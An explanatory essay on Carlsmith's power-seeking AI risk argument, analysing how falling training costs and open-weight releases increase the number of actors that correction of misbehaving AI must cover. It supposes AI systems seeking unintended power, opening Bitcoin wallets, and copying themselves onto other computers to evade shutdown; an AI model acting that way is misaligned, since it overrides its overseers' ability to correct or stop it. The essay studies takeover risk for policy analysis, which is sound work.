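# Falling training costs, open weights and the growing number of actors that correction of AI risk must cover

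## What is the correction premise, and whom must it cover?

Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of the world from humans. In this scenario, AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend, gain power because power helps with almost any goal, and leave people permanently unable to take it back. Researchers class this as an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been. There are no past cases from which to estimate the scenario's probability, so people who want a number often split it into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. This is called a risk decomposition.

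The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most discussed arguments about AI risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make plans and carry them out; and that understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. The middle column below gives Carlsmith's credence, or degree of belief, in each premise, assuming all the premises above it are true. The last column gives the running product of these credences.

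| Premise, in plain words | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% | 14% |
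| 5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and asked readers not to put much weight on it. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that reach the same end without satisfying every premise. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which he wrote when he changed jobs in late 2025, is more pessimistic in tone but does not clearly give a higher number. It puts the probability that the technology destroys the future of the human species in the "double-digit" range. This estimate has no 2070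 deadline and covers more than the six premises, so it is not a direct update of the 5%.

### Where correction enters

Between the fourth premise and the fifth, Carlsmith considers how people might respond once an AI system has begun to seek power in ways that nobody intended. They may well notice, and may prevent the system from getting or keeping that power, which Carlsmith calls "correction". In his easy example, laboratory staff see that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and they shut the system down. In his hard example, a system has broken into an unknown number of computers around the world and left copies of itself on them.

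Correction can happen before premise 5. Carlsmith thinks premise 4 might be false partly because he expects warnings from weaker systems first, and people may respond to them well enough to avoid the trillion dollars of damage. If they don't, correction has to succeed at premise 5. The probability that the first four premises all hold is about 14%, and in that case misbehaving AI has already done damage equal to roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. The probability of premise 5 determines how much of that 14% becomes permanent loss of control. Carlsmith thought it possible, but far from certain, that the world "gets its act together at that point".

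"Correction premise" is a convenient name for this fifth step, though Carlsmith does not use it. Thorstad (2026), who disputes premises 3 and 4, calls the fifth "Disempowerment" in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The name "correction premise" can mislead in two ways. The premise states that correction fails, so a high credence in it is bad news. And the 60% that Carlsmith assigns to the premise being false is not all successful correction. It also includes cases in which the systems fall short on their own because they lack money, computers or secrecy, cases in which other misbehaving systems get in their way, and perhaps some odd cases in which humans end up sharing power with AI systems that they cannot dislodge.

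The total is quite sensitive to this step. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland multiplied his own credences for the same six premises and got 30%. He gave premise 5 a credence of 80%, twice Carlsmith's. That difference is the largest source of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his 30%, although his higher credence for premise 3 contributes nearly as much.

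Premise 5 concerns the effect of AI systems "in aggregate". Carlsmith argues that many systems of similar strength, built by different people and competing with one another, could leave humans as powerless as a single dominant machine would. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or human institution rules it. Premise 5 is therefore false only if humanity keeps its power against everything that anyone deploys before 2070. Stopping the most alarming system of a given year may be only a small part of that. Carlsmith writes that people would have to correct the problem "and to prevent it from re-arising". He also counts the number of actors able to build such systems among his key risk factors, and he expects that number to grow unless someone actively prevents it.

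Lifland complained that the layout of the argument makes this easy to forget. Readers of premise 5 tend to picture a particular system, or set of systems, and ask whether it would win. Lifland thought it better to ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which *no* actor deploys a system that disempowers humanity. If such a state is hard to reach, very high credences in premise 5 could be justified, though people are reluctant to write them down. Carlsmith replied that the state matters and that his report could have stressed the need for it more. He did not accept Lifland's wider proposal, to estimate the chance of a good future rather than the chance of catastrophe, because that would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI.

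### Who counts as an actor

An actor is a company, state, group or person able to train, modify or run an AI system of a stated capability. The definition specifies capability because a university may be an actor at one level but far from being one at the next. Carlsmith describes roughly the same group as decision-makers at a lab, a company or a government who choose whether to deploy. Actors are worth counting separately from AI systems because correction usually depends on them. When a system seeks power, someone has to be watching it and be willing and able to stop it.

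There are three ways to become an actor of this kind, or something close to one, and they differ in who can shut the AI system down.

The most expensive way to get a model is to train one. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in FLOP. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They also point out that training at this scale is a hard engineering problem that takes skilled people as well as computers. An actor who manages it holds the weights, and as long as no one else has a copy, that actor can turn the model off everywhere.

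An actor can also use someone else's weights instead of training a model. Trained weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Sometimes the file is stolen, and Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal it. More often the developer releases the model with open weights, meaning that its parameters are publicly available for download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from full open source, a standard that most "open source" AI models do not meet because their developers keep back the training data and the training process. The missing data hardly matters for correction, because the weights are enough to run the model and change it, including by removing its safeguards. A developer can release a closed model's weights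 at any time but cannot undo the release, because other people then have copies that the developer can neither monitor nor switch off.

The cheapest way to use advanced AI is to pay for access. Most users send requests to a model on the developer's computers, through an app or a programming interface (API), and never hold the weights. The provider can set limits, monitor use and cut a customer off. Its control is imperfect because, as Tse and colleagues observe, providers see little of what customers do with the answers. Pilz and colleagues add that some services let customers partly retrain a model of their own. Still, a provider can stop the model for all its customers, whereas no single actor can stop it for everyone who holds a copy of the weights. For premise 5, then, customers mostly add to the provider's burden, while each holder of weights is one more actor whom correction has to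 reach.

It is well established that releasing weights moves the ability to monitor and stop a model from one developer to many holders, but whether this makes a loss of control more likely, and by how much, is still an open question. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave that risk out of their framework because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and they undertake to add it if evidence appears. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open models itself, but this is a fair description of the current evidence. They also note that the largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so the number of downloads overstates the number of capable actors.

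### A fixed level and a moving frontier

"More and more actors can build advanced AI" can mean two different things, and one can be true while the other is false.

The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, though *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition: some writers compare a model with today's best, others ask whether it could be dangerous, and governments often set a threshold of training compute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, and lets the boundary move as the technology does. By that definition, a model can drop out of the frontier without changing. A model that could do serious harm when it was released has the same abilities two years later, when it is no longer among the best.

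A fixed capability level stays where it is. One picks an ability, say breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided, and asks who can produce a system that has it. (A compute threshold in law is something different again. As training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same ability, so a system at the fixed level can slip under the legal line.)

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to show how access to a capability can spread without changing the order of the actors. Let *i* be the money an actor spends on training compute, and let *f*(*i*) be the performance that this money buys. Better chips and better algorithms raise *f* year by year. The smallest *i* that buys a fixed level of performance therefore falls, and more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. The same improvements also raise the performance that every budget buys, including the largest,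 which is the performance effect. In their illustration, nobody can reach a certain "Capability X" at the start. Then a large investor reaches it, later a middling company, and finally an individual. By the time the individual reaches X, the large investor has moved well beyond it.

The illustration assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares in the improvements and that actors can use only models they trained themselves. The paper then relaxes all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, so the group at the frontier could even shrink while the group at level X grows. Released weights, by contrast, make a capability available to people who could never have paid to train it.

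Which of the two groups matters for premise 5 depends on whether defences keep pace with AI. As Carlsmith stresses, a system's chance of taking power depends on the opposition it meets as well as its own ability. Defences will improve over time, partly through the use of better AI. If they keep pace, an old level of capability becomes less dangerous and the frontier deserves most of the attention. If they do not keep pace for some kinds of harm, every actor that reaches the old level adds a new risk.

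Suppose three companies can build a dangerous system today. Each company's system tries to gain power, and each time the company's staff notice, shut it down and repair it. Two years later, thirty actors can build an equally capable system.

The first success showed that people could catch and stop systems of this level, at least in companies with that much money, staff and outside scrutiny. It got the world through two years, and it probably left behind methods of detection and perhaps some new law. But it did not show whether the other twenty-seven actors could do the same. They may be less careful or less closely watched, or may never have heard of the repair. The original three must also succeed again with their next models.

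How the twenty-seven gained the capability makes a large difference. If they only bought access from the three companies, they do not belong in the count, and the three can still cut them off. If they downloaded weights that one of the three released, somebody must notice trouble and act in twenty-seven more places, and the company that trained the model cannot intervene directly in any of them. If they trained their own models, those models may also differ from the original ones in ways that make the original repair fail. Meanwhile, the three companies have probably moved on to stronger models, so an observer who counts only the actors at the frontier will still count three.

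## How fast does the cost of training to a fixed capability fall, and for whom?

The cost of training a model to a given capability has fallen very fast in the cases researchers have tracked. Pilz and colleagues cite two examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that, a fall of about threefold a year.

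If dangerous capabilities became cheaper that fast and everyone benefited from the savings, the number of capable actors could grow from three to thirty within a few years. Whether everyone benefits depends on where the savings come from.

### From dollars to performance

Pilz and colleagues divide the path from money to performance into two steps. Money buys compute, and training turns compute into performance. Let *i* be the investment in dollars, *b* the compute budget in operations, and *p* the performance of the finished model. Then

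*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*)

The function *f*ₕ stands for hardware price-performance, or how many operations a dollar buys. The function *f*ₐ stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how good a model those operations produce. Putting one inside the other gives

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

which is the single function *f*(*i*) of the previous section, taken apart. Both pieces improve with time.

The access effect comes from holding performance still. Let *p*ₓ be the performance at which a model gains Capability X. The smallest investment that reaches it is

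*i*ₓ = *f*ₕ⁻¹(*f*ₐ⁻¹(*p*ₓ))

The inner part of this formula gives the number of operations that X requires, and the outer part gives their cost. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations and better chips reduce the cost of each one, so *i*ₓ falls. The performance effect is the rise in *p* when *i* is held fixed instead.

To put numbers on this, suppose hardware improves by a factor *h* every year and algorithms by a factor *a*. After *t* years the price of X is

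*i*ₓ(*t*) = *i*ₓ(0) ÷ (*h* × *a*)ᵗ

An actor reaches X in the year when this price drops below its budget. Suppose X costs $100 million at the start, and the three actors in the earlier illustration have budgets of $100 million for the large investor, $5 million for the middling company and $50,000 for the individual. If the price falls 4.5-fold a year, the company reaches X after two years and the individual after five. If it falls 2.2-fold a year, the company needs nearly four years and the individual more than nine. In both cases, by the time the individual can afford X, the investor's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $200 billion at the start.

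The simple formula assumes that *h* and *a* are the same at every budget, which the general model does not require. It also assumes that X arrives at a known level of performance. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" for quantitative measures, such as a model's error when it predicts text, and "capability" for what the model can do in the world. A capability may appear quite suddenly even though performance usually improves smoothly, so a price curve alone is not enough to predict when X will arrive. Some tasks also have a performance ceiling, where the leaders have little left to gain while everyone else catches up. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

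### Chips

The hardware half is easier to measure. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, somewhat faster than the roughly two years that Pilz and colleagues give for 2006 to 2021. But performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

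This figure applies to buyers of new chips. Rental prices depend on demand as well as on how good the chips are, so in a shortage they can rise even while each new generation offers more performance per dollar. The 49% is therefore a better guide to costs for a company that fills its own data centres than for a university group that rents by the hour. The largest companies may do better still. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect their internal teams to get these chips earlier and pay less for them than outside customers do.

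### Algorithms

No one reports algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers have to infer it from models. The usual starting point is a 2024 study of several hundred language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight months. People usually quote this as threefold a year, but the figures agree only loosely, since 22,000-fold over eleven full years is closer to 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later tried to work out which inventions had produced the gain.

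Most newer estimates from public data on released models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and, using its main statistical method, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls sixfold each year. A simpler check groups models into narrow capability bands and fits a line to training compute over time in each band with at least three suitable models. These fits suggest a fall of about tenfold a year, but individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold.

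*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, applies the same idea to models from 2023 to 2025. It counts only models that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year in the median across levels, and about 60-fold in an average that gives more weight to levels with more trustworthy estimates.

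Trend lines of this kind often rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that is a 240-million-fold gain. Ho gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and acknowledges that work across the whole field is weak, including the 2024 study. That study wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho's best guess is still a tenfold gain per year once all stages of training are counted, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, but Ho warns that these numbers might change from one day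 to the next.

Experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took the best-known public training recipe and text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, better recipes and text together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Better text alone improved it 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better recipes.

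Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. However, the estimate he relies on most is for the falling cost of running a trained model, and only the other three concern training. Official summaries have stayed near the older numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

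| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments with small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates, mainly of running costs | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Published models on a common scale | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
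| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | Judgement, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Record-efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |

Some of the ranges cover 95% of the probability and others cover 80%. Patel and Han's range covers one standard deviation and leaves out the largest sources of uncertainty, such as whether they chose the right tests.

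The sources also measure different things. The high estimates track the lowest cost at which anyone reached a given test score, by any method. These methods include later stages of training, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one whose cost is not counted. Patel and Han measured how much published methods help someone who starts from scratch with a small budget. For an actor who trains independently, a threefold fall per year is a sensible middle value, and a 1.5-fold fall is a slow case supported by experiments.

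### Where the 22,000-fold came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild Ho's total from its parts. They describe a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, *f*(*C*). If the old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*). Earlier work mostly treated this gain as a constant, but writing it as a function of *C* allows for methods that help large training runs more than small ones.

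The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They used a tiny model, with 3.6 million parameters, and a fixed target for its error in predicting text. Most components had a fairly small effect. A newer way of telling the model where each word stands in the text cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) by 1.67, and a change in how the network keeps its internal numbers in a stable range by 1.87. The choice between common schedules for the size of the weight adjustments made less than 5% difference.

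Multiplying these factors together does not give the combined gain. The most important comparison is between a modern transformer and the LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the transformer needs 21.7 times less compute, but the measured figure was 7.9. Swapping single parts exaggerates how much each one contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

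Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so their values come from other papers: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These bring the total to about 76-fold, and Ho's estimate is nearly 300 times larger.

To look for the missing gains, researchers trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Some prediction error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining error fell as training compute *C* increased, in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for the modern transformer and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM. At equal error, the transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as *C* to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage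 rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and the fitted curves put it at about 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets. An older transformer design without the later refinements improved with scale almost exactly as fast as the modern one, so those refinements seem to help small and large runs about equally.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of one more change, a new balance between model size and training text, also depends on scale. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. An influential rule from 2020 favoured bigger models too strongly, and the researchers behind a model called Chinchilla corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction by assuming that developers followed the old rule and then switched.

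At 2023 training budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the reconstruction attributes a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla correction, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms so that the shares add up. Ho's total is still 6.5 times larger.

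The result for 2023 is uncertain because it lies some five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which stop at around 10^17 FLOP. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, with the curves fixed to the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, and a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023, before training for long reasoning became common. The qualitative finding is more reliable, since the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all the variations that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

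Gundlach and colleagues' list of such changes is probably also incomplete. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points to later work on mixture-of-experts designs in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Gundlach and colleagues count these designs as a flat twofold gain, but the later papers estimate a gain of sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP or 20-fold at 10^20, and growing.

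### Why small actors gain less

Developers who kept training at a small scale have missed much of this progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring through hardware. Forethought, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose budgets followed the historical rise in compute. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every thirteen months, or 1.9-fold a year, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

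Measured progress over LSTMs can grow without making a fixed capability cheaper to reach. Suppose a large company first reached Capability X in 2024, using a transformer. Developers have since trained bigger transformers, which outperform LSTMs by an even wider margin, so anyone who measures progress against LSTMs will find more of it every year. This doesn't make X cheaper, because the first model to reach it was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models improves 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

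After a company first reaches a capability with a large training run, reaching it again becomes cheaper only through methods that were developed after that run or that the company failed to use. If one of these methods is a new design whose benefit grows with scale, the cost could drop suddenly and sharply, because the capability required a large run. Between such designs, followers would have to rely on small refinements and better data. Costs may fall threefold a year on average over a decade, but that rate could still be badly wrong for a particular three years.

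Data may partly make up for this. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting text helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while a large model can absorb nearly everything. The datasets Patel and Han used are free to download. But growing secrecy at the leading companies works against small developers. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, such knowledge now spreads mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs, and other people having the same idea.

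### The price of a $100 million run

With hardware improving 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 1.49 × 3 = 4.47 each year. Over three years it falls by a factor of 4.47³, or about 89, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.1 million. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress.

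| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cost after three years | Cost after five years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $14 million | 11.5 |
| 1.5-fold | $9 million | $1.8 million | 5.7 |
| 3-fold | $1.1 million | $56,000 | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | $30,000 | $140 | 1.7 |

The last row shows the danger of extrapolating from two or three years of rapid change. Hardly anyone believes that $140 will buy in 2031 what $100 million buys in 2026. But even the two middle rows, both easy to defend, differ by a factor of 32 after five years. Many companies and universities could afford $1.8 million, while $56,000 is also affordable for many private individuals.

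The same calculation can be repeated for an actor who cannot buy better chips and has to rely on algorithms alone. If algorithmic progress cuts costs threefold a year, the cost of the run falls to $1 million after 4.2 years instead of 3.1. If it cuts costs 1.5-fold a year, this takes 11.4 years instead of 5.7. Restrictions on chips therefore delay others for much longer if algorithmic progress is slow.

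### A projection from 2024, two years on

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre (2024) projected that the cost of training to a fixed capability would fall by a factor of 3.7 each year. He assumed that the price-performance of chips doubles every 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model equal to GPT-4, whose final training run he put at $50 million in 2022, would cost $4 million to train in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Scharre describes the fall over five years as roughly 1,000-fold, but his rates give about 740-fold.

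In 2023 the US government required developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Scharre projected that the price of a run that size, which depends only on hardware, would fall from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029. Because algorithms also improve, he expected the price of matching what such a run could achieve in 2024 to drop below $1 million by 2028.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Scharre considered a scenario in which the restrictions worked perfectly and Chinese laboratories could never get chips better than those of 2020. Matching the frontier would cost them nearly four times as much as it cost their competitors in 2024 and about ten times as much by 2027, and would soon become unaffordable. But better algorithms would keep lowering the cost of reaching older capabilities. He concluded that the restricted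 laboratories would trail the leaders by only two to three years at any given level of capability, provided that new algorithms remained widely available.

His assumptions have held up fairly well. Chips have improved a little faster than he assumed, at least for those allowed to buy them. His rate for algorithms, about 2.7-fold a year, lies within most of the newer ranges and well above what Patel and Han found. A comparison in Ho's Epoch AI article is also consistent with that rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of between twofold and fivefold a year. It is harder to say whether $250,000 can now train a model as capable as GPT-4, because developers often keep even their training compute secret, and a cheap model that learned from a more expensive one would not settle the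 question.

Scharre's estimate of a two-to-three-year delay has not been properly tested, because it assumed controls without gaps and the real ones had several. Scharre noted that Chinese firms had bought about 100,000 slightly weakened Nvidia chips before a new rule banned those too, that smugglers were reportedly bringing in others, and that Chinese laboratories could still rent computers through cloud providers. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months rather than years, and with less training compute, but it did so while these gaps existed and may also have learned from the outputs of American models.

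### What the compute bill leaves out

All these prices are for one successful training run. Developers also pay for failed runs and preliminary experiments. Scharre estimates that the whole effort behind a leading model of the GPT-4 generation cost around $100 million, of which the final run was roughly half. Because followers know that the capability is achievable, and often roughly how, they can skip some of this work but not all of it. An OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5, whom Ho quotes in the Epoch AI article, says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. An actor who can afford only one large run has no cheap way to find out which ideas will fail.

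Skilled staff are scarce for a related reason. As a training run grows, the adjustments to the weights can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and work spread over thousands of chips can become very slow. Patel and Han think that better model designs have been valuable mainly because they prevent such failures, and that their own efficiency figures mostly leave out this benefit. Much of the know-how for avoiding these failures is in the heads of people who have done it before, and leading companies can pay these people more.

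Data also costs money. Free collections of web text are good enough for a respectable general model. For specialised skills, the leading companies buy material from human experts and build practice environments where models learn by trial and error. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and that Surge AI, a data supplier, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

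There is no reason to expect salaries or expert data to become several times cheaper every year. Once compute for Capability X costs only $56,000, a single experienced engineer costs more than the compute, so further progress in chips and algorithms makes little difference to who can afford the project.

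## What do released weights add to cheaper training?

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives away the result of the training run, along with the benefit of the money spent on salaries, expert data and failed experiments. Cheaper training adds actors gradually, as the price drops below each one's budget, while a release spares everyone the cost of training on the same day.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost a little under $5 million at the hardware prices Scharre projected for 2026. If that cost falls 4.5-fold a year, a group with $50,000 would have to wait about three years before it could pay for an equivalent run, and it would still need engineers and data. Because the weights are open, the group could instead have downloaded Kimi K2.5 in January and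 spent the $50,000 on running it.

Weights are also often released before training costs have fallen far. Open-weight models have recently matched the test scores of the best closed models after two to ten months, depending on who measures. If the computing to train the first model with Capability X costs $100 million, then at the same 4.5-fold rate of decline it still costs $61 million after four months and $29 million after ten. If weights with Capability X are released by then, most of the actors who have X will have downloaded it. In the earlier illustration with three budgets, the middling company had to wait two years for X and the individual five. With releases, the company's wait may be well under a year, and the individual's depends on how small a computer can run the model.

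### Why a release is permanent

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently gives up the control a closed provider keeps, including the ability to strengthen safeguards later or withdraw the model. The safeguards built into the released model are often easy to remove.

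Releasing a model's weights makes correction harder mainly because the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Suppose a developer discovers, six months after launch, that its model sometimes saves copies of itself on other computers during long tasks. If the model is closed, the developer can take it offline that afternoon. If the weights are public, the developer can only post a warning and a repaired version and hope that people switch. Some users will never hear about the problem, and others will have retrained their copies for their own purposes and will not want to do that work again.

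People also want open weights partly because they are permanent. AISI, which needs open weights for some of its safety research, notes that users can keep their data on their own machines and build on a model that no provider can alter or discontinue. A developer who made weights revocable would therefore remove that permanence as a benefit to users.

### How far behind are open models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. Most estimates are based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. These estimates differ in which benchmarks they use and how they define catching up.

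Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it compared when closed and open models first reached each score. Open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag had varied a lot, and for a while in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

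In May 2026 Epoch AI used a slightly different method. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 ECI points, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. "Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because an open model meets it by outscoring the closed one in just 5% of the random resamples that Epoch uses to represent uncertainty. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the lag grew to six months. Changing the definition of catching up moved the estimate by two months, which is more than the difference between the two studies, so the studies are weak evidence that the gap has widened.

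A measure based on task length gives a similar result. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data and finds that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. At the rate closed models have been improving, this lag means they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

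*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags depend on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

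They also depend on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when Moonshot began selling access to the model in October, before releasing the weights, Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models on a different index, behind Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored lower. Someone who looked only at that index could easily conclude that the gap had almost closed.

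### Public tests, private tests and hacking

Developers can study public benchmarks and train their models on similar questions, but the questions in private benchmarks are withheld. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, found that open models were four to six months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. For most benchmarks, it set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

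The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them harder for the public tests. Epoch suspects that its own estimate is too low for the same reason. But part of the difference may come from how people run private tests. Testers often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and bugs in those companies' software sometimes make a model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped closed models reach that benchmark's thresholds sooner. The larger figure is probably still the better guide to ordinary work, because nobody can train on the exact tasks that users will bring.

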